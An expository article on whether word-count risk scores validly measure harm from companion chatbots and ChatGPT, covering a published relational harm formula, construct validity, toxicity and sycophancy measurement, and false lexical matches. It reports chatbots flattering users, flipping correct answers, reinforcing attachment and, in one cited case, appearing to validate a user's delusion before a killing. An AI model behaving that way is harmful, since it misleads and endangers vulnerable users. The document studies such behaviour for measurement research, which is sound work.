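# Validity of composite lexical risk scores for conversational AI

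## How a composite lexical risk score is computed

To compute a composite lexical risk score, an analyst counts chosen words and phrases in a text, weights the counts and adds them up. The analyst then reads the total as a level of risk or harm. In work on conversational AI, the text comes from exchanges with systems such as ChatGPT or Replika (a companion app whose users often treat the chatbot as a friend or partner), or from what people write about those systems elsewhere. Depending on the score, a high total might stand for a user in distress, a chatbot that flatters too much, or a software update that hurt people attached to their companion. Whether such a reading is valid depends a good deal on how the total is calculated.

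A composite lexical risk score counts words from fixed lists and combines the counts into a single index. Both steps are older than chatbots. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) lists dictionaries (fixed word lists) among the main tools of automated text analysis before large language models. The practice of combining indicators comes from official statistics. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written for people who rank countries on things like competitiveness, defines a composite indicator as several indicators "compiled into a single index on the basis of an underlying model".

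### From text to total

The analyst first chooses the texts and the unit to score, which could be a single reply, a whole conversation, a forum post, or everything one person wrote in a year.

The analyst next chooses what to count. A *marker* is a word, phrase or text pattern that the analyst counts as a sign of something else, as "heartbroken" might be a sign of emotional attachment. A *lexicon* is a fixed list of markers, usually grouped in categories. A small one might hold "heartbroken" and "best friend" under attachment, and "glitch" and "crashed" under software faults. Lexicons can come from an expert's judgement, from statistics or, lately, from a language model's suggestions. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a statistically derived grief lexicon of 2,357 words and short phrases that earlier researchers had found to distinguish posts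 in grief forums from other writing.

A program then searches each text and counts the matches. Long texts contain more matches than short ones whatever their content, so the analyst divides the number of matches by the number of words to get the *marker density*. Three matches give a density of 0.05 in a 60-word post and 0.005 in a 600-word post. Builders of country indices similarly divide by population or GDP, which the European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* recommends for fair comparison.

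Some dictionaries give each word its own weight, so that "great" counts for more than "okay", while others weight each category and treat all the words in it alike. Either way, the analyst puts the measures on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds the products to get the *composite score*. For example, if a reply gets 0.6 for flattery and 0.2 for deference, and each has a weight of 0.5, its composite score is 0.4. Many scores also cap either the total or each part before the addition, to keep one extreme count from outweighing the rest.

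The last step, which some scores omit, is to compare the total with a *threshold*, the value above which a text, user or model counts as high risk. People can then check the flags against their own reading of the texts, using two measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that contain what the score is meant to detect, and *recall* is the share of texts containing it that get flagged. If 50 of 1,000 posts describe real distress, and a score flags 80 posts, 40 of them correctly, precision is 40/80, or 0.5, and recall is 40/50, or 0.8. To calculate either measure, someone must first read and label a sample of posts.

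### A published formula: the relational harm score

Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, describe a composite lexical risk score in full, including every search term. They call it the relational harm score, H(r), where r is one record, either a Reddit post with its title or a comment.

Their lexicon has 321 terms in five categories. Four of the categories cover "bugs", the users' word for anything that goes wrong with the app:

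- functional errors (50 terms, among them "crash" and "black screen")
- language processing (51, such as "scripted" and "gibberish")
- contextual understanding (55, such as "forgot my name")
- lost progress (79, such as "memories wiped")

The fifth category holds 86 intimacy terms, including "i miss", "best friend" and "heartbroken". The list began as five seed terms, including "glitch" and "not working", and definitions of the four bug categories. The researchers used Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 to expand the seeds into the full list, then reviewed and accepted it.

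The matching program ignores capital letters and accepts a term anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word, which lets in some false matches. It tries long phrases before short ones, so that "scripted response" counts once and does not count again as "scripted". Two densities follow from the counts:

I(r) = intimacy matches ÷ words in the record

B(r) = matches from all four bug categories ÷ words in the record

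The third ingredient is negative sentiment, which Vidler and Middleweek measure with VADER, a widely used tool (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014). VADER has a list of about 7,500 words, emoticons and slang terms, each with an average human rating between −4 and +4, and five rules that adjust the ratings for features such as negation, capitals and exclamation marks. It uses these to compute an overall sentiment score between −1 and +1 and the shares of the text that are positive, neutral and negative. H(r) uses only the negative share, averaged over the sentences of the record and written neg(r).

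When a record contains at least one intimacy term and at least one bug term, the formula is:

H(r) = 0.4 × min(50 × I(r), 1) + 0.3 × min(50 × B(r), 1) + 0.3 × neg(r)

In every other case, H(r) = 0. The expression min(x, 1) is the smaller of x and 1, so it caps the value at 1. Multiplying by 50 means that a record reaches this cap at one match per 50 words. All three parts range from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1, so H(r) also stays between 0 and 1.

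An invented 40-word post contains one intimacy term ("best friend") and one bug term ("glitch"), and its average VADER negativity is 0.15.

| Part | Raw value | Times 50 | After the cap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy density | 1/40 = 0.025 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.400 |
| Bug density | 1/40 = 0.025 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.300 |
| VADER negativity | 0.15 | not scaled | not capped | 0.3 | 0.045 |
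| H(r) | | | | | 0.745 |

Two matches contribute 0.7 of the 0.745 because of the weights and caps. If the writer had written "problem" instead of "glitch", the post would contain no bug term from the lexicon and would score 0.

A composite score can also be computed by multiplying its parts instead of adding them. In the same paper, Vidler and Middleweek define an emotional intensity score as the intimacy density times 100, capped at 1, then multiplied by neg(r). The invented post gets 0.15 on that score.

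"Relational harm" is a strong name for H(r), which the authors used to sort posts and comments for reading, without setting a threshold. They wanted to know what complaints about a broken companion reveal about users' attachment to it. They analysed 14,081 records that fitted their categories, out of roughly 158,000 posts and comments made in Reddit's Replika community between March 2017 and 1 January 2021, mostly before the app used large language models. Only 976 of the records, about 7 per cent, contain both intimacy language and a bug term, so the score is zero for all the others. H(r) ranks records highest when they combine dense intimacy language, dense error language and negative sentiment, and these were the most relevant to the authors' argument.

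Vidler and Middleweek also acknowledge the limits of their method. They chose the weights and the factor of 50 by hand, giving intimacy the largest weight because in their theory relational language is the main sign of a disrupted bond. They did not measure precision or recall against human-coded posts, but they recommend doing so. They argue that the study is interpretive, makes no predictions, and has no agreed ground truth for intimacy with an AI to test against. That seems reasonable when the score is used to make a reading list, since an irrelevant post near the top wastes only a minute of a researcher's time. Using the same score to measure how much harm an app causes would require evidence that the study did not set out to collect.

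### Whose words, and what does the scoring

H(r) applies to what people post about a chatbot. Other scores apply to what the chatbot writes or what its users type. The same word can have a different meaning in each of these kinds of text.

Off-the-shelf products already score the chatbot's own words. *Score any text. Detect sycophancy*, a free web service, checks replies against 17 safety phrases ("As an AI language model"), 15 stock openings ("Certainly!") and 47 patterns of flattery and deference. It sorts the flattery and deference patterns into tiers of severity, with "Good question" in a low tier and "I stand corrected" in the highest, and returns a composite score. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compared samples of generated text on VADER and on LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that sorts words into psychological categories) to detect whether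 a provider had quietly replaced the model behind a service.

Users' words are harder to obtain because the conversations are private. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 766 people donated 187,093 conversations and filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on recent depressive symptoms. Participants with at least moderate symptoms used 30.83 first-person singular pronouns per 1,000 words, compared with 25.32 for the rest. They also used more absolutist words, such as "always" and "never" (4.33 per 1,000 words, compared with 3.68).

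Public posts are the easiest text to collect. In a large-scale study, Yuan and colleagues examined the Reddit histories of Replika users from a year before to a year after each person's first post in a Replika forum. Such posts are indirect evidence of the conversations and come only from people who chose to write in public.

An analyst who pools these kinds of text may not be able to tell whose language produced the score. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT's replies, analyzed on their own, also varied with the user's symptom level, so a count over the whole transcript would mix the user's language with the system's response to it.

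The scoring method can also vary. A word list counts markers under fixed rules. A trained classifier is a statistical model that learns from labelled examples which features are associated with the target. A *model judge* is a language model that labels or rates text by following written instructions. Sehgal and colleagues used all three in one study. They calculated pronoun rates from word lists and used gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to assign labels such as "loneliness" and "negative self-focus", which they treat as exploratory and unvalidated. They then used a classifier to identify participants with at least moderate symptoms from language alone. Its precision was 0.341 and its recall 0.487, so about two in three of the people it flagged did not have symptoms at that level, and it missed about half of those who did. Sehgal and colleagues judged this too weak for screening.

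A classifier can work much like a word list. The best classifier in that study took LIWC word rates as its input, so it was also a weighted sum of word counts. Its weights were fitted to the training data, whereas the researchers chose the weights in H(r).

### Why word lists appeal

Word counting is attractive because it is fast and cheap. Hutto and Gilbert reported in 2014 that VADER scored a collection of texts in a fraction of a second on an ordinary laptop, while a more complex trained model could take tens of minutes, or hours if it still needed training. But cost alone no longer justifies choosing word counting over a model judge, because the saving now depends on the model. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) estimates that one annotation costs between 0.002 cents and 28 cents. At those rates, labelling each of the 14,081 Replika records once would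 cost between 28 cents and about 3,900 dollars, and more if the texts were longer than those in the benchmark.

A better argument for word lists is that people can inspect them. Anyone can read the 321 terms behind H(r), delete one they object to, and recompute the score. When a word list flags a post, the analyst can point to the words responsible, which is much harder with a large trained model. But a readable list isn't necessarily predictive. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026) reviews depression research and accepts the LIWC categories as an interpretable way to describe language, but finds no proof in that literature that they add predictive information once modern representations of speech and text are available.

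A fixed list also gives the same count every time it is applied to the same text, while model judges often give different ratings. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) reports a test in which three models from OpenAI and Google repeatedly rated call-centre conversations on 213 measures of the caller's state and related matters. Only 31 of the measures met the paper's criteria for reliability. Not all model ratings are this inconsistent. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT-4 rated the personalities of public figures almost identically across ten repetitions. *Slop Guard* (Tramel, 2026), a developer's account of building a checker for formulaic AI prose, explains that Tramel rejected a model judge as slow, expensive and inconsistent, and chose mechanical rules instead.

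Some word lists also perform very well on the task their makers tested them on. On about 4,200 tweets, VADER's scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.881, nearly the same as a single human rater's 0.888. That result drew on more than 90,000 human ratings of individual words and a further round of ratings for whole tweets. The H(r) lexicon has had no comparable check, and the evidence for its VADER component concerns sentiment in tweets, not harm to people who use a companion app.

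## What the score is supposed to measure: language, behaviour, risk and harm

Vidler and Middleweek's relational harm score is calculated only from word counts and a sentiment rating. A composite score like this could represent any of four things. The first and most modest is *language*, the words and phrases in the text. The second is *behaviour*, what the chatbot does with those words, such as flattering the user or claiming to have feelings. The third is a *risk factor*, an observable behaviour that people think makes harm more likely but is not itself harm. The fourth is *harm*, an actual bad outcome for a person, such as worse symptoms, self-injury or lost relationships.

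Each step from language to behaviour, risk and harm requires more evidence. A program can measure the language by counting words. A reader or a good classifier has to interpret the exchange to identify the behaviour. Calling that behaviour a risk factor requires some knowledge of what tends to follow it, and establishing harm requires information about the person, much of which never appears in the conversation.

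Language, behaviour, risk and harm come apart in fairly ordinary cases, such as these invented ones:

| Case | Language | Behaviour | Risk factor? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes "I missed you today" to a lonely user, who cheers up and phones a friend | Affectionate | Claims an emotion | Perhaps, if it happens often | None; the user benefits |
| A chatbot courteously agrees that a user's neighbours are poisoning him | Calm and polite | Endorses a delusion | Yes | Depends on what the user goes on to believe and do |
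| A chatbot writes a chapter of a thriller, on request, full of death threats | Violent | Writes fiction | Probably not | None likely |

A score that counts affectionate and violent words would rank the delusional exchange last, although it is probably the most dangerous of the three.

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) count an unqualified "I miss you" from a chatbot as a claim to have emotions, and they treat such claims as a risk factor. They add that a single affectionate reply may be benign, while repeated or escalating ones may not be.

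Chatbots appear to have politely endorsed delusions in real conversations. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a clinical viewpoint article from King's College London, recounts the publicly reported case of a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. In conversations he had shared online, ChatGPT appeared several times to validate his belief that she had poisoned him and was secretly monitoring him. The case cannot establish that the replies caused the deaths. A reply can agree with a delusion without using any alarming words.

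Fiction is a problem even for tools that read more than single words. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into separate groups, including practical planning and narrative role-play. Akpinar and colleagues left requests for role-play out of their training data, then applied their detectors to real Replika conversations. A model judge flagged 26.7 per cent of the replies as claims to have a physical body. Of the flagged replies, 77.1 per cent contained actions narrated between asterisks, the usual notation for role-play, compared with 25.1 per cent of the others. The researchers could not tell whether the flagged replies were real claims or narrated actions that the judge had taken literally.

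### Construct validity

Researchers can count words directly, but they have to infer emotional dependence from other observations. Psychologists use the term *construct* for something that a score is meant to measure but that has to be inferred in this way. *Construct validity* is the degree to which theory and evidence support interpreting a score as a measure of its construct.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) established the term "construct validity". Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). That figure and a description of the study are enough if the test only has to predict sweating. If someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become relevant, such as that it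 might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat at the same news.

Cronbach and Meehl decide between these explanations by looking for a pattern across many results. In their example, the test also correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. A word score for emotional dependence on a chatbot would need similar support. It should rise with other measures of dependence, but not merely because someone writes a lot or enjoys romantic role-play.

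Cronbach and Meehl also warn against treating the comparison measure as the truth. A psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid also relies on a limited sample of behaviour, perhaps including how the patient straightened a desk blotter. If a test agrees with the psychiatrist, both are picking up something in common, but it may not be rigidity. The same caution applies when researchers check a word score against posts that human readers have labelled as distressed.

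In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. On this view, Vidler and Middleweek's score can be valid for making a reading list without being valid as a measure of harm. Messick's account also covers the consequences of using a score, including unintended ones.

Messick names two ways an interpretation can fail. In *construct underrepresentation*, the measure omits important parts of the construct. For example, a list of distress words might have no terms for sleeplessness. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, something other than the construct affects the score. Which influences are irrelevant depends on the construct. The threats in the thriller would distort a measure of danger to the user but belong in a measure of how much violent text an app shows to children.

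*The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), proposes a much simpler rival definition, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, which has a chapter on the same argument, defends the consequence that validity is not a matter of degree. Validity is a fact about the test, which *validation*, the activity of gathering evidence, may or may not reveal. Borsboom also objects to accounts that rest on correlation, because almost everything correlates with everything else to some extent, so every test would count as measuring almost everything.

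Under the causal condition, a score on a user's words could in principle measure distress, because distress can change how the user writes. If a chatbot's words contribute to harm, they are among its causes, so a score based on them can at best predict harm, much as the number of cigarettes someone smokes predicts lung disease without measuring it. The separation isn't complete, because Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT's replies also varied with the user's depressive symptoms.

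Messick's approach is easier to apply to a score with several uses, because it allows a separate verdict on each. Borsboom's causal question is still worth asking, because a composite can predict an outcome reasonably well without measuring any single thing.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this tradition to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. They ask developers to keep a construct separate from its *operationalisation*, the assumptions and formulas that turn observable data into a number. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe two steps in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. Researchers first turn a broad, often disputed concept into an explicitly defined construct, then build an instrument to measure it.

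For a companion app, the concept might be relational harm, and the construct might be grief after an update that changes the companion's personality. The instrument would be the word list, the weights and the formula. An analyst who goes straight from the concept to the word list has no definition to help identify missing words.

Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the danger with COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but police sometimes arrest innocent people, and many crimes lead to no arrest. Comparing COMPAS with other tools that rely on arrests would not expose this problem, because they share it. Similarly, two chatbot risk scores with overlapping word lists could agree because they share the same flaws.

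### Toxicity and sycophancy

Toxicity has the longest record of any construct in automated text scoring, largely because of Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and is closing it at the end of 2026. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models.

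Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". This definition includes a prediction about readers, and Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence against it. In one experiment, removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there and how much they viewed. In a study of Facebook and Twitter, hostility towards an opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares and retweets. Toxic conversations on Twitter also tended to have larger and deeper reply trees. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the same toxic text can repel some readers and engage others, so the effect depends on the reader and is not a property of the text.

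This is strong evidence against a universal effect, but it doesn't directly test Jigsaw's definition. Someone can leave an unpleasant thread and keep scrolling through the feed, and a long tree of replies may come from the people who stayed after others left. Jigsaw would need to know who leaves which discussions and why, and a single sentence, the usual input to Perspective, doesn't contain that information.

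The public definition of toxicity is also narrower than the rules given to the people who labelled the training data. The definition requires a comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave the conversation, but the labelling rules required only one of these. A polite comment could therefore be labelled toxic if it was tedious enough to make readers leave, as could a rude joke that drove no one away. Jigsaw trained the model on these labels, so its scores reflect a broader construct than the public definition describes.

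Researchers then stretched the construct further. Some studies asked about hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models and used the toxicity score to answer, without acknowledging the difference. The cost can be large. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's agreement with human coding of incivility reached an F1 of only 0.33, whatever cut-off the researchers chose. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.)

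*Sycophancy*, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear, is a newer construct with even less agreement behind it. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Almost all the experts (94.3 per cent) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they differed a good deal when they rated 24 short descriptions of chatbot behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, so one expert's ratings are a poor guide to another's. The average over all 106 experts had a reliability of 0.960, which means that the group as a whole produces a stable ranking of the behaviours.

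Some of the disagreement may arise because a one-line description omits the surrounding conversation, but the ratings also follow a pattern. Experts recognised deference to a user's opinions whether it was open (an average rating of 1.13) or expressed through framing and omission (1.20). They also recognised open flattery of the user as a person (1.15), but were close to neutral on subtler forms of such behaviour, such as a deferential tone or softened criticism (0.14).

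Word lists can capture some kinds of sycophancy more easily than others. Explicit praise is easy to list, and experts mostly agree about it. Selective evidence has no characteristic vocabulary, although experts consider it just as sycophantic. The behaviour rated highest in the survey was changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user objected. A chatbot might write "I stand corrected" when it does this, but it might write the same words when it accepts a valid correction, which Ye and colleagues treat as the opposite of sycophancy. A lexicon written by one or two researchers also depends heavily on what they count as sycophantic.

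Existing tests of sycophancy can give opposite results for the same model and both be correct, because they measure different behaviours under that name. SycEval, which examines whether a model gives in when a user disputes a fact, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered, while ELEPHANT, which examines validation and framing in personal advice, ranked Gemini as the least.

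A Californian bill, SB 1119, defines excessively sycophantic behaviour by its effects, as likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". This is close to a definition of harm, whereas most researchers' definitions concern the behaviour itself. A count of flattering phrases could not establish a breach of such a law without evidence that the phrases impair anyone's choices.

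Unclear constructs are common in language model testing generally. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2 per cent defined what they measured, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions concerned something contested, such as "harmlessness", so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4 per cent) offered some evidence of construct validity, but the reviewers counted even an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better as evidence.

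Yu and colleagues found similar problems in 210 benchmarks for AI safety. Only 38 per cent had definitions or measures based on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Yu and colleagues describe the usual structure as a proxy of a proxy, in which a set of prompts stands in for safety and a number computed from the model's answers stands in for performance on those prompts. A word list adds another proxy, because the words in an answer stand in for what the answer does. Yu and colleagues warn that cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily halve users' exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to real outcomes.

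### The case for measuring risk instead of harm

Akpinar and colleagues respond to this difficulty by giving up the attempt to read harm from conversations. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Psychological harm depends on the individual user and on circumstances that a monitoring system cannot see.
2. Harm may emerge over many exchanges, so no single reply need contain it.
3. The records of a running service lack the information that would reveal harm, such as changes in a user's mood or relationships.
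4. Some chatbot behaviours have a plausible route to harm, and a reader can recognise them in a single reply.
5. Developers have more direct control over the model's behaviour than over any other part of the interaction.
6. Developers should therefore detect these behaviours reply by reply and combine the detections over whole conversations, as measurements of risk factors.

They apply the argument to eight behaviours:

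- **Claiming consciousness:** the model asserts self-awareness, subjective experience or a wish to go on existing.
- **Claiming human experience:** it presents itself as having a childhood, a family or hobbies.
- **Claiming physical embodiment:** it describes having a body, a location or bodily sensations.
- **Claiming emotions:** it attributes feelings or personal desires to itself, beyond ordinary politeness.
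- **Attachment reinforcement:** it asks the user to stay or come back for the sake of its own needs.
- **Human-replacement encouragement:** it presents itself as better than human relationships, or as a substitute for them.
- **Unconditional-agreement promise:** it promises to support the user's beliefs or decisions whatever the evidence.
- **Privacy-violation encouragement:** it helps the user to spy on someone or expose their private information.

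The first three premises seem sound, and they count against any score that claims to detect harm from text alone. The fifth explains why a company would look at its model's replies, and doing so also limits how much sensitive user material its staff must label. Most of the dispute will be about the fourth, because a plausible route to harm is weaker than a demonstrated one. In medicine, smoking counts as a risk factor because studies have linked it to disease, and most of the eight behaviours lack comparable evidence.

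The choice of behaviours also reflects what is convenient to measure. Akpinar and colleagues required each behaviour to have a plausible route to harm, a definition narrow enough for reliable labelling, and visibility in a single reply. Only the first requirement concerns danger. The third excludes slow changes over a conversation, however dangerous they are. The polite reply about the poisonous neighbours also seems to match none of the eight behaviours, because it endorses one belief without promising to agree in future.

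The detectors in Akpinar and colleagues' study perform fairly well, with an average precision of 0.86 for the best system on replies that a person had labelled. But the researchers concede the main objection, that this is a separate matter from whether the behaviours contribute to harm. They also state that a detection is not evidence of harm to any individual and that nobody should use it to judge particular users.

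The researchers found that the behaviours cluster. In 705 conversations from a study of people whose chats showed signs of delusion, after a reply that reinforced attachment, the next reply was about seven times likelier than average to do the same. This supports combining detections over a conversation, because isolated detections would miss the pattern. The pattern is still only in the chatbot's behaviour, and the researchers call for long-term studies that connect such patterns with what happens to users.

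Developers of a composite lexical score could make the same argument, and "risk factor score" would be a more defensible name than "harm score". They would still have to show that the score's words identify the behaviours. Akpinar and colleagues check this link against human labels, whereas anyone using a bare word list assumes it.

### Harm without an unsafe sentence

Clinicians give another reason to doubt scores based on individual replies. Morrin argues that a person can deteriorate over days or weeks of conversation without the chatbot producing an overtly unsafe sentence. The person may use the chatbot compulsively, sleep badly, withdraw from other people and think about little else. Harmful spirals often last hundreds of exchanges, but 68 per cent of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed rely on single-turn interactions.

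The evidence for this argument is mainly clinical accounts, publicly reported cases and surveys that associate heavier use with worse outcomes. It makes gradual harm credible but cannot show how common such harm is or how often the chatbot causes it. Morrin acknowledges this gap and calls for research to replace anecdotes with rates and effect sizes.

Marker density is badly suited to measuring harm that grows with exposure. Suppose a companion app produces one affectionate phrase per 100 words. A user who reads 1,000 words a day sees 10 such phrases, and one who reads 10,000 words sees 100. The density is 0.01 in both cases, so a score based on density would miss the tenfold increase in exposure. An analyst could add the total number of matches or the hours of use to the score, but these would also rise for someone who spends all day getting help with programming.

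Counting over longer periods would still not show the user's state of mind. Morrin points out that two people can write similar things while one is agitated and fixed in a belief and the other is calm and open to doubt. In psychiatry, the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least, and a patient whose speech seems detached from reality may pose no danger to anyone. Morrin therefore wants researchers to ask users after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue, and then to track their sleep and behaviour. Consenting patients could also donate transcripts, which researchers would link to health records of hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm.

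## What a word match shows and what it misses

A match shows only that a string of characters occurs in a text. To count it as a sign of flattery, hostility or attachment, the analyst has to assume that the writer used the words in the expected sense, in their own voice and about the expected subject. If that assumption is wrong, the match is a false positive and lowers precision. The score also misses any behaviour expressed in words that are not on the list, which lowers recall.

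### Matches with the wrong meaning

The crudest false match occurs when a marker appears inside a longer word. In their published rules for the relational harm score, Vidler and Middleweek count a term anywhere in the text. Their bug terms include "lag", and their intimacy terms include "erp", users' abbreviation for erotic role-play. In the invented sentence "I flagged how it interprets my question", "flagged" contains "lag" and "interprets" contains "erp". One match of each kind in seven words puts both densities far above the cap of one match per 50 words, so they add their full 0.4 and 0.3 to the score. The sentence scores 0.7 if VADER finds no negative word in it, although it mentions neither a slow app nor erotic role-play.

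That result follows from the stated substring rule. It doesn't show how the rule affected Vidler and Middleweek's results, because nobody has published how often such matches occur in the Replika posts, and Vidler and Middleweek also read posts themselves. Plenty of ordinary words have the same problem. "Overpriced" contains "erp", "village" contains "lag", and "unscripted" contains "scripted", which has the opposite meaning.

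A programmer can remove these errors by requiring each match to begin and end at a word boundary. The list must then include every form of each word, since "glitch" no longer matches "glitches".

Matching on word boundaries doesn't distinguish between a word's senses. "Connection" is an intimacy term, and "connection error" is a bug term. The program removes overlaps only within a category, so "connection error" counts once as intimacy and once as a bug. The score requires both kinds of language to find people upset about a companion, but someone who writes "connection error" about failed wifi also meets that requirement.

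*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) provides a more careful lexicon for detecting hostility and pressure that users direct at chatbots. One category covers *jailbreaks*, attempts to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. Most of the lexicon's patterns match only at word boundaries, but ordinary sentences can still trigger them. The sentences below are invented, but the patterns come from the two published lists.

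| Source of the error | Text | What matches | What the writer is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "No glitches since Tuesday" | "glitch", a bug term in Vidler and Middleweek's list | Reporting that the app works |
| Another everyday use | "I said yes when she proposed" | "I said", demanding speech in Zeng and colleagues' list | Telling a story |
| Quotation | "My boss called my report a waste of time. How do I reply?" | "waste of time", an insult in the same list | Asking for advice |
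| Fiction or role-play | "Write the scene where the villain whispers, 'I will end you'" | "I will end you", a threat in the same list | Asking for a story |
| Specialist vocabulary | "Make this code compile without warnings" | "without warnings", a jailbreak in the same list | Programming |

Negation looks like the easiest of these to fix. VADER already has a rule for it, but in the relational harm score that rule affects only the sentiment part, not the counts of bug and intimacy terms. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011), a study of word lists in finance, treats a positive word as negated if "no", "not", "none", "neither", "never" or "nobody" is among the three words before it. It doesn't check negative words for negation, because a company is unlikely to write "not terrible earnings" in its annual report. Users of a companion app do write things like "it's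 not broken any more", and an analyst who applied the finance rule unchanged would count "broken" there as negative.

### Specialist vocabulary in financial reports

A word list developed for one field can be very inaccurate in another. Finance researchers had been measuring the pessimism of company documents with the Harvard dictionary, a set of word lists developed for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald applied its negative list to 50,115 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008. By their classification, 73.8 per cent of the matches came from words that are not typically negative in finance. "Tax", "cost" and "liability" describe ordinary business, and "vice" usually refers to a vice-president.

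The exact percentage depends on the two researchers' opinion of each word, but they also tested their view against the stock market. They compiled their own list of 2,337 negative financial words, about half of them also on the Harvard list. They sorted the reports into five groups by the proportion of negative words and compared stock returns in the few days after filing. The Harvard list produced no clear pattern. With the financial list, companies whose reports contained a higher proportion of negative words tended to have lower returns.

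The correlation for individual reports was still very weak, at −0.021 (compared with −0.004 for the Harvard list). The two lists gave broadly similar results once the researchers reduced the weight of very common words, which suggests that a few frequent words caused much of the difference between them. Seven words, among them "tax", "costs" and "capital", made up over a quarter of all the Harvard matches, so it makes sense to check a lexicon's most frequent terms first.

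Some false matches only add noise. Nearly every company mentions tax, so counting the word makes gloomy and cheerful reports harder to tell apart without favouring either. Other false matches, such as "mine", "cancer" and "crude", introduce bias because they indicate that a company is in mining, drugs or oil. In the 1999 report of the Coeur d'Alene Mines Corporation, "mine" alone accounted for over 25 per cent of the negative matches. A researcher who found that negative reports went with low returns might therefore only have found that mining shares did badly that year.

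A distress score for chatbot users could go wrong in the same way. If its word list included "pain" and "died", a nurse who used a chatbot to edit ward notes would score higher than almost any other user.

### Automated text and the anger of 11 September

A computer can send the same phrase thousands of times, so one misclassified word in an automated message can distort a whole dataset. This happened in a study of messages sent to American pagers on 11 September 2001, which WikiLeaks had put online. The archive contained 573,000 records from over 85,000 pagers, according to Mainz University's *Sadness, fear, anger* (2010). In 2010, the German psychologists Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff used LIWC to count words of sadness, anxiety and anger in the messages. They reported that anger rose throughout the day and ended almost ten times as high as it began.

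In Pacific Standard's *An Emotional Timeline of Sept. 11, 2001*, the psychologist Steven Neuberg soon offered a plausible explanation for the trend. He suggested that anger grew as people learned more about the attackers' likely motives, but cautioned that pager users might not be typical.

Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, found that much of the trend in anger words came from automated messages. Of the 16,624 anger words she counted, 5,974 (35.9 per cent) were in nearly identical messages to a single pager, telling someone to reboot a computer. These messages were labelled "CRITICAL", and LIWC counts "critical" as an anger word. Pury's spreadsheet showed the messages line by line, whereas LIWC reports only totals, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought*.

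This error produced an upward trend because the computer's share of the traffic grew during the day. Its messages began at 11:42 in the morning, and by 3:30 in the afternoon the pager was receiving about 46 of them every five minutes, while people were sending fewer messages as the day went on. If the computer had sent the same share of messages all day, it would have raised the measured level of anger without creating a trend. When Pury removed the computer's messages, the correlation between the time of day and the number of anger words per message fell from 0.84 to 0.20.

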